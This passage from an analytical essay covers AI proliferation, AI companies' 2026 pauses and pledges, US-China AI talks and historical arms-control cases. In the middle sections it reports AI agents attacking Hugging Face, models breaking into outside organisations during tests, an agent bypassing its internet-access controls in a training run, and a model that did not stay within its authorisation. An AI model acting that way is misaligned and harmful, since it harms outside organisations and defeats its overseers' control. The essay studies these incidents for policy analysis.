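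Epoch AI's own list of models shows how easily such rates can become implausibly high. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about a sixth of the compute of the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and scored seven points higher. That implies a gain of at least 2.8-fold a year, close to Ho's figure. But the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 matched the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was only three months older, with an eighth of the compute. Taken at face value, this is a gain of several thousandfold a year, which is faster than anyone's methods improved. Anthropic was presumably not trying to reach that score with as little compute as possible, and DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of stronger models.

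Proliferation depends on how fast followers catch up, which favours using the higher rates. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, can read some of the methods and can often question a model that has already reached it. But part of this speed comes from having somebody to follow. If the leaders halted or hid their work, the rate would probably fall toward the lower figures, and a follower that had trained its model to do well on public benchmarks would be further behind than its scores suggested. I would not put much weight on the 1.1-year figure. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a monopoly on AGI would last little more than four years before many others could afford the training run, and open release or theft could end it almost immediately.

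### Holding a model and improving it

Someone who holds the weights of an AGI would still need compute for experiments to turn it into a superintelligence. Running a copy may be cheap. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run in its simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If AGI cost as little to run, a small company could afford a large staff of AI workers. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a nine-to-one ratio of experiment compute to final training compute for OpenAI. At that ratio, a group that wanted to advance beyond a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, instead of copying one, would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, at a cost of $140 million.

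The leaders are further ahead than that. If OpenAI's share of world compute was 10% to 15%, it had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s or more, several hundred times what the $14 million run needs. It could run several hundred times as many copies of an AGI to do research, with compute left for their experiments.

Chinese developers' results are the best evidence against treating compute as a firm barrier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 six months later, with a training run that Epoch estimates used little more than a hundredth of the compute. The Grok figure is speculative, and Moonshot is among the companies accused of distillation, but these caveats are unlikely to explain all of so large a difference. A shortage of chips therefore did not stop Moonshot from catching up, though it is less clear whether a developer with so few chips could have reached that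 level first.

A group that wanted to stay hidden could not easily rent a single large data centre, so it might spread its training over many small sites. Ordinary internet links are far too slow for the usual method, in which the chips exchange results after every step. Instead, each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with the others'. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens, with computers on three continents. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took 6 × 10²² operations, about a hundredth of Kimi K2.5's training and less than one part in 16,000 of the 10²⁷-operation run.

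Later projects have trained larger models in this way, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) is easier to distribute, since each site can generate its own attempts and send back only the results. But every site that trains a copy has to hold the whole model in memory, which for a frontier model takes racks of costly chips rather than home computers. Suppose distributed runs stayed the size of INTELLECT-1 and only training methods improved. A run would then match the 10²⁷ run after almost nine years if efficiency tripled each year, or after a little over four if it rose tenfold each year. Runs will presumably grow, which would shorten both times, but the estimates still suggest that for some years the people best placed to develop a proliferated AGI further will be those with large data centres, which are hard to hide.

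## Pauses and pledges by AI companies and governments in 2026

The companies with the largest data centres spent much of 2026 deciding whether to slow down. None had yet built AGI or faced a runaway, so their situation was at best an approximation of the decision Aguirre describes. But each had seen its own systems misbehave and knew that several rivals were within a few months of it. Their behaviour is better evidence about racing than an experiment with a £2 prize, because they had billions of dollars at stake.

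### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The third version of the policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

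This condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader similarly takes only as much care as its lead allows when every team's capability is known. Gan's simulations provide a serious argument for such a rule, since a leader that slowed down late raised the global risk if its follower kept racing. But if all the leading developers adopted the rule while they were only a few months apart, quite possibly none would ever pause.

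According to Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, Anthropic pledged in June to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. The blogger predicted that Anthropic would never have to slow down, because at least one rival would always refuse. The prediction is probably right if the pledge covers many companies. If each of the eleven American and Chinese developers counted earlier independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is only 31%.

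### OpenAI stops and restarts

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, specifically the training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had classed as having critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

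By September the leaders of both companies were asking others to slow down with them. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported OpenAI's appeal on 9 September. Two days later, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If its training chips could also serve customers, a pause in training would have cost it less than usual.

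Employees of frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which bound no company but showed that some of the people doing the work wanted it to go more slowly. Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came out on 12 September. By his own summary, he asked companies to give outside evaluators the access that employees have, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman promised to match it. He accepted that a shift toward safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Neither company had to slow down to keep this promise, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the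 essay.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the controls on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, but OpenAI's later account supports the training-run incident as the cause. The company said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, which left the length of the pause to its own judgement.

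A few days later, Reuters reported a decision that outsiders could check more easily. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Customers can see that a product has not been released, but not whether its developer is using it for research.

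### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Anthropic meant to use the time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

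Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial in this industry because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size. The Epoch scores quoted earlier partly support his argument, since six weeks is about half the gap between the first and fourth American developers in May.

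The delay may have slowed Anthropic by less than six weeks, though. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued inside the company. If researchers find better methods or cleaner data during the delay, the run that starts in January will be better than the one that would have started in November. How much of the lost time they recover depends on how much they can learn from small experiments, the same question that is unresolved in the dispute over compute and labour.

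OpenAI published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause was a real competitive disadvantage and that they do not know whether rivals follow comparable standards. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. According to Business Standard, OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that take longer over testing and security do not lose out to faster ones.

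Google did not slow down in those weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last one leads an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. It had planned to start pre-training their successor that month.

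### Could anyone check?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay.

Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, which said the company had recently chosen to delay a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights. Investors read about this as a risk of buying the stock five weeks before the public heard about it as an example of responsible conduct. The shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion.

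The prospectus also contains evidence against the critics. Because a false statement in it could bring legal penalties, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. It would have had little reason to tell investors this if it only wanted to look responsible.

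WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence about the cost of the delay the company had just announced. Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay, and on the same day the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes, which forced some funds to buy it.

Anthropic's defenders can also point to changes the company has made. According to Mynavi News, over several months it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is moving more than 100 others. It now requires its most sensitive models to be trained and run on a tightly restricted cluster. It has also put the general release of some newer models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Earlier, it had withheld Mythos from general release between February and June,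 and Amodei said the delay probably erased a large part of the company's lead of several months.

Moving engineers off the main product is expensive, and it is hard to do just for show because the engineers would notice. Holding back a release costs revenue but doesn't necessarily slow AI research, because the company can still use the model internally. Anthropic tested Mythos, among other models, on research decisions while withholding it from the public.

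Independent evaluators could settle some of the dispute. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and judged that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Amodei says evaluators with employee-like access have since begun work. They would be well placed to report when a training run starts, if Anthropic lets them publish the date.

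Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a different objection that would hold even if every date were verified. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is for Anthropic to adopt good safety practices that competitors then copy to recruit staff and win customers. The strategy works best for the company in the lead, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then racing towards both better standards and superintelligence, and drawing others into both races. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks those standards are still far too low. A six-week delay does not address this objection, because it leaves the strategy unchanged.

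### What a two-week wait slows

Anthropic's other measure concerns recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei regards this as a small first step toward a speed limit and wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier developer.

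At present the wait would slow research very little, because researchers can keep using the old model. If the new model would make capability research 30% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take just under 11 days with the new one, so researchers would lose a little over three days. For a company that produces such a model every three months, that is a slowdown of about 3.5%.

The wait slows research more as the feedback loop speeds up. If a new model arrived every month and each one doubled the speed of research, the wait would delay research by seven days in every thirty. If each model had to help build the next, no cycle could be shorter than two weeks, however capable the models became. This makes the wait useful as a speed limit, which should have the most effect when progress is fastest.

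However, the rule covers only new models, so it does not limit gains from running old ones more cheaply. Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, and many methods serve both. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei does not say in his essay whether anyone checks compliance or logs which jobs used the model. The pressure to reclassify a project as safety work would be strongest in a fast race, when two weeks matter most.

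### The White House

Companies that fear their rivals can ask a government to restrict them all at once. In 2026 the American government was mostly unwilling to do so. President Trump rejected AI guardrails in mid-September and vowed at the end of the month never to "stifle" the technology. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes a White House summit on 24 September where Chinese leader Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs.

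Five days later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its provisions concern how companies supervise their work, so a company could meet all of them while developing AI as fast as it liked.

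The signatories include all five of the American laboratories whose computing power Epoch AI tracks, and the leading designer of their chips. Aguirre's argument about centralisation depends on the assumption that a small number of developers can be brought to an agreement. Trump got them to sign one, but he did not ask them to slow down.

Trump's language changed somewhat in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen, China, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred term for AI in general, but acknowledged that the technology had some bad elements. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. In the same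 appearance he urged towns to accept more data centres and said that he would not let American companies build them abroad.

### A hotline without a threshold

The United States and China began to talk about AI before their leaders met in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two governments discussed AI on 21 September, during trade consultations. After the summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for either side to warn the other of a serious AI incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

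Two months later that was still unclear. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover pre-release evaluation of advanced models, human control and the reporting of serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that it had found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

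Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. He thought an AI agent breaking into another country's websites would be a likely trigger. Several other analysts thought an initial exchange about risks would be enough to count as a success.

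Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Two days later the Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still gave the date only as November. Neither government appears to have announced a result, so it is uncertain whether the dialogue took place.

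Even a working channel would do little to support a pause, because it would carry news only of accidents that a government chose to report, whereas Gan's agreement depends on each side discovering what the other is hiding. But if an AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, an early warning through the channel could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an American attack.

### Is China's government racing?

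People who argue against American restraint usually assume that China would not hold back. One of Amodei's reasons for opposing a stop is the danger of authoritarian states building AI first. The assumption is true of some Chinese companies. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. But a company can have that goal without there being a national programme, and the evidence about the Chinese government is less clear.

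China's published policy emphasises the use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for adoption of technologies such as AI devices and agents to exceed 70% across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xi's public statements have consistently called for human control of AI, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Chinese account of the November meeting repeated this call. Such statements are easy to make, particularly for the side that is behind and would gain most if the leading side slowed down.

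How China uses its chips is more informative about whether it is racing to superintelligence. Dozens of Chinese developers compete, whereas a government in a hurry would have good reason to pool its scarce computing power in one or two projects and to buy every foreign chip it could get. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Accepting worse chips now for independence later looks more like preparation for a long contest than a sprint, though a government in a hurry might also avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply halfway through a training run.

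The evidence on the other side is plausible, but it does not show that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than an adversary. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, argues that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. A government can want a faster army and a strong AI industry without intending to build a system it might not control. But Beijing could change its mind quickly if it became convinced that the United States was about to win.

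American policy may encourage that conclusion. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Each government could race out of fear of the other, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

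Whether China is racing matters less for a short pause than the debate suggests. If Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, an American pause of a few months would not put them ahead, even if China were racing as hard as it could. Amodei accepts that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. Only other American companies could overtake an American company within six weeks, and the US government has authority over all of them.

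### How much depended on rivals

The table sets out the main steps by how long they lasted and whether they depended on what competitors did.

| Step | Length | Condition on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Mythos from general release | About four months | None |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | None |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Several weeks | None |
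| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | From September until satisfied with safeguards | None |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | None |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | At least six weeks | None |
| Anthropic's policy on pausing without safeguards | No pause so far | A significant lead |
| Anthropic's June pledge to slow down | Never took effect | Every rival does the same |

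Companies held back without waiting for each other, which a simple account of racing would not predict. They did so for weeks or a few months, mostly after their own systems had caused trouble. They bore the losses themselves, and nobody outside the companies can say how large those were. Steps that required rivals to move first, or to be far behind, produced no restraint.

Even combined, the pauses did not stop the field. Each company delayed no longer than its lead allowed, and others kept releasing models in the meantime. This is consistent with Aguirre's claim that competitive pressure makes a runaway harder to curtail, but the companies had reasons to continue even without rivals. Amodei opposes a stop partly because he thinks AI will bring great benefits and can be made safe, and OpenAI's leaders hold a similar view.

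Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Unlike the policy Anthropic adopted in February, this promise has no condition about competitors. It depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe, and they would have to reach that conclusion while their shareholders, staff and customers hoped for the opposite.

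## Historical cases of dangerous technologies held back

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that limits on a weapon depend on whether they are feasible and whether states want them, which means weighing the weapon's military value against its horrors. To compare cases on these terms, we can ask four questions: how many parties could build the technology, whether they needed a scarce material or facility, whether others could detect cheating, and how much a party expected to gain by going first. The first two questions bear on Aguirre's claim about centralisation, and the last bears on his claim about racing.

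### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government was considering giving them up. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run all nuclear work with military uses. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

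Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher. Violators would face swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. A survey of Soviet resources would come first, and the United States would hand over its bombs last. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying all bombs first, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and letting each country punish its own violators. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it.

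*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that better diplomacy probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan asked it to give up both at once. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study finding that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

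Many American officials were not very worried about an arms race, because they expected to stay ahead. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He relied partly on a shortage of uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's output. But the Soviet Union found enough ore in its own territory and in the parts of Europe it occupied, and got help from spies. It tested a bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Two American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

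The early nuclear arms race is a bad precedent for the idea that centralisation is enough. The field could hardly have been more concentrated, with the United States holding the bomb and the Soviet Union its only serious rival, yet the two could not agree because both expected the bomb to matter enormously. The United States also did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union, the second of Aguirre's four endings, although several American generals favoured a preventive attack. It had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, so an attack might not have worked. By 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 between them.

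### Why there are nine nuclear states

Less ambitious measures did better. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as much weaker than the body the plan proposed in 1946. A 1963 treaty banned most nuclear tests. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members gave up the right to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA inspects these other members' nuclear plants.

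In March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four when he spoke. China tested a bomb in 1964, India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Israel had probably built weapons by then, which brought the total to seven in 1975. Pakistan and North Korea have since raised it to nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

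Kennedy warned of fifteen or twenty nuclear powers "unless we are successful", so the actual total of seven doesn't show how wrong he was. It doesn't show how much the treaty achieved either, because many countries that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to. American protection made a bomb less valuable to West Germany and Japan, for example, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret programmes.

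The materials needed for nuclear weapons also made them easier to hold back. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy depends on a well-defined set of techniques and on specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large and expensive plants to make. A government that knows how a bomb works can still be years from having one, and in that time others can inspect, bargain, impose sanctions or attack, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But inspectors missed much of the secret programme that Iraq pursued afterwards, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

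Non-proliferation is the best historical support for controlling compute, because compute, like nuclear material, depends on conspicuous plants and a few specialised suppliers. But Groves's mistake about uranium shows that a rival may find another source. Controlling materials is also much less effective once someone has a finished model, because weights can be copied at almost no cost, whereas giving a second country a bomb means building another one. South Africa could show inspectors that it had dismantled all six of its bombs, but the publisher of an open-weight model could not show that every copy had been deleted, because it would not know how many there were.

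### A ban that one side ignored

Biological weapons need no scarce material, and many countries could have made them. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned the entire class of weapons but had no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it had set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, to expand its work on biological weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The American government was suspicious, but foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after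 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

The Soviet Union had broken the treaty for fourteen years before a senior insider exposed the programme. Even the accident at Sverdlovsk, which only raised suspicions, came four years after the treaty took effect. In the main version of Gan's model, by contrast, a country has at most twelve months to catch its rival.

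The deception did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Those weapons had also made the ban easier for Nixon to accept. The United States could do without biological weapons, and their spread would have given poor countries a cheap way to kill Americans. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had really stopped. The American renunciation was sincere, but it did not reassure the Soviets because they had no way to check it.

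### Biologists who paused

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines pieces from different organisms. They feared that a laboratory might accidentally create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer viruses. The request was not legally binding, but nobody is known to have defied it.

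The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions suited to the risk, but that the most dangerous ones should still wait. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

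So the scientists slowed their research without capping it or stopping it for good, and they used the time to agree on rules. This was relatively easy because fairly few laboratories did the work, and many of them had the same funders. A scientist who cheated would also have had to publish the results to get credit for them. Commercial pressure came later. Genentech, the first well-known company to make drugs with the new methods, was founded in 1976. The next year a team in San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to copy the rat gene for insulin, used carrier DNA that officials had not yet certified as safe. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved carrier DNA.

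Biologists are now trying to stop work on mirror organisms at a much earlier stage. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and organisms generally use only one. A mirror organism would use the other form throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They feared that mirror bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. Several had previously considered creating such an organism a long-term goal of their research.

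The warning has won a lot of support. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* says mirror organisms are widely expected to be at least a decade away, but falling costs could increase the number of groups able to try to make them. It calls for countries to agree on red lines well before then. UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a global moratorium, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Science Focus reports that scientists know of no group actively trying to make a mirror organism.

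The legal position in 2026 is much weaker. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, states that the most dangerous research should not be done anywhere "in any circumstance", but it works by withholding federal money. According to Clemson University's summary, the research it bars from funding includes creating mirror organisms. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that its wider restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. No binding global ban exists, and many of the funding rules do not cover private research.

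Scientists also disagree about how early on the path to a mirror organism a ban should begin. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, but the methods for making them would also help someone build the organism. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota built a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals, and it could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, but it combined separate components into a working system. AI developers would similarly struggle to decide which research to stop, and useful AI systems are much closer to the dangerous ones than a mirror-image drug is to a mirror bacterium.

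### What the successful cases had in common

| Case | Who could build it | Scarce material or facility | Could others see cheating? | Expected gain from going first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | One state had the bomb and another was pursuing it | Uranium, though less scarce than Groves thought | Only with inspections that Stalin would not accept | Very large | No agreement |
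| Non-proliferation | Dozens of states, given time | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Often | Large for threatened states, smaller for protected ones | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states | None | Rarely | Modest for states with nuclear weapons | Huge secret Soviet programme |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | A fairly small number of laboratories | Specialised enzymes, soon widely available | Yes, when scientists published | Scientific credit, with profits still uncertain | Held for seven months |
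| Call not to build mirror life | Nobody yet | Rare expertise and a large budget | Partly, for example through orders for materials | Little beyond scientific fame | No known attempt |

Restraint was generally easier when people expected to gain little by going first. The number of builders is a poorer guide, since the 1946 case had the fewest and produced no agreement. This is consistent with Aguirre's view that controllers must also be free of pressure to race, which in 1946 they plainly were not. It suggests that two frightened powers could be harder to restrain than a hundred laboratories with little to compete for.

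A scarce input can make a technology easier to hold back even when the motives to build it are strong. Threatened states badly wanted the bomb, but they needed plants to make it, which gave others time to intervene. Compute is a scarce input for AI in 2026, as enriched uranium is for nuclear weapons, but AI developers expect gains at least as large as those the superpowers expected from the bomb in 1946. Research on better algorithms is also easier to hide than a uranium plant.

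*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The biological weapons ban fits this pattern, since the powers that negotiated it had nuclear weapons as a substitute. If this pattern holds, governments will be more willing to give up superintelligence when less autonomous AI can provide most of what they want from it. Such AI would satisfy a government that wants medicines and economic growth, but not one that fears a rival will use superintelligence to defeat it.

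### Aguirre's nuclear analogy

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre hopes that AI developers might come to see their race as suicidal, and he bases this hope on the end of the Cold War. He thinks the superpowers agreed to major arms reductions once they understood nuclear winter, essentially ending the arms race.

The dates fit this account only in part. The studies that made nuclear winter famous appeared in 1983. By then the American stockpile had already shrunk by about a quarter from its 1967 peak, while the Soviet one kept growing until 1986. In November 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1987 they agreed to scrap an entire class of missiles, and the first treaty to make deep cuts in long-range weapons followed in 1991. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today.

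Gorbachev later said that models of nuclear winter had spurred him to act, but he also had a failing economy to rescue, and many of the cuts came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Each side had known since the 1960s that the other could destroy it in retaliation, and both went on building for another two decades, so knowing that nobody could win was not enough by itself to end the arms race. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, says that the SALT agreements of the 1970s did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but prepared the way for later treaties.

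The cuts were also easier than a halt before superintelligence would be. Once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, further warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar limit to the strategic value of AI. Each superpower also kept thousands of warheads, enough to destroy the other, as insurance against cheating. A country that stopped short of superintelligence would have no comparable insurance if its rival carried on. Its position would be closer to that of the superpowers in 1946, when an agreement would have required one to give up the bomb and the other never to build it. Even the later agreements did not last, and New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

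AI developers accept part of the analogy. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But in their November essays, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders write as though a careful developer can reduce the danger, so they do not see the race as suicidal regardless of who wins. A nuclear attacker could not have escaped nuclear winter by being careful, because soot from burning cities would have cooled the attacker's country too.

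To change developers' minds, someone would probably have to show that superintelligence would escape even a careful builder's control. Aguirre thinks the argument for this is already close to a mathematical fact, but the leading developers evidently disagree. Evidence might persuade them without being conclusive, though. In 1986, some scientists argued that a nuclear war would affect the climate less than the first studies had suggested, and Gorbachev still took the danger seriously.

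### How much history can show

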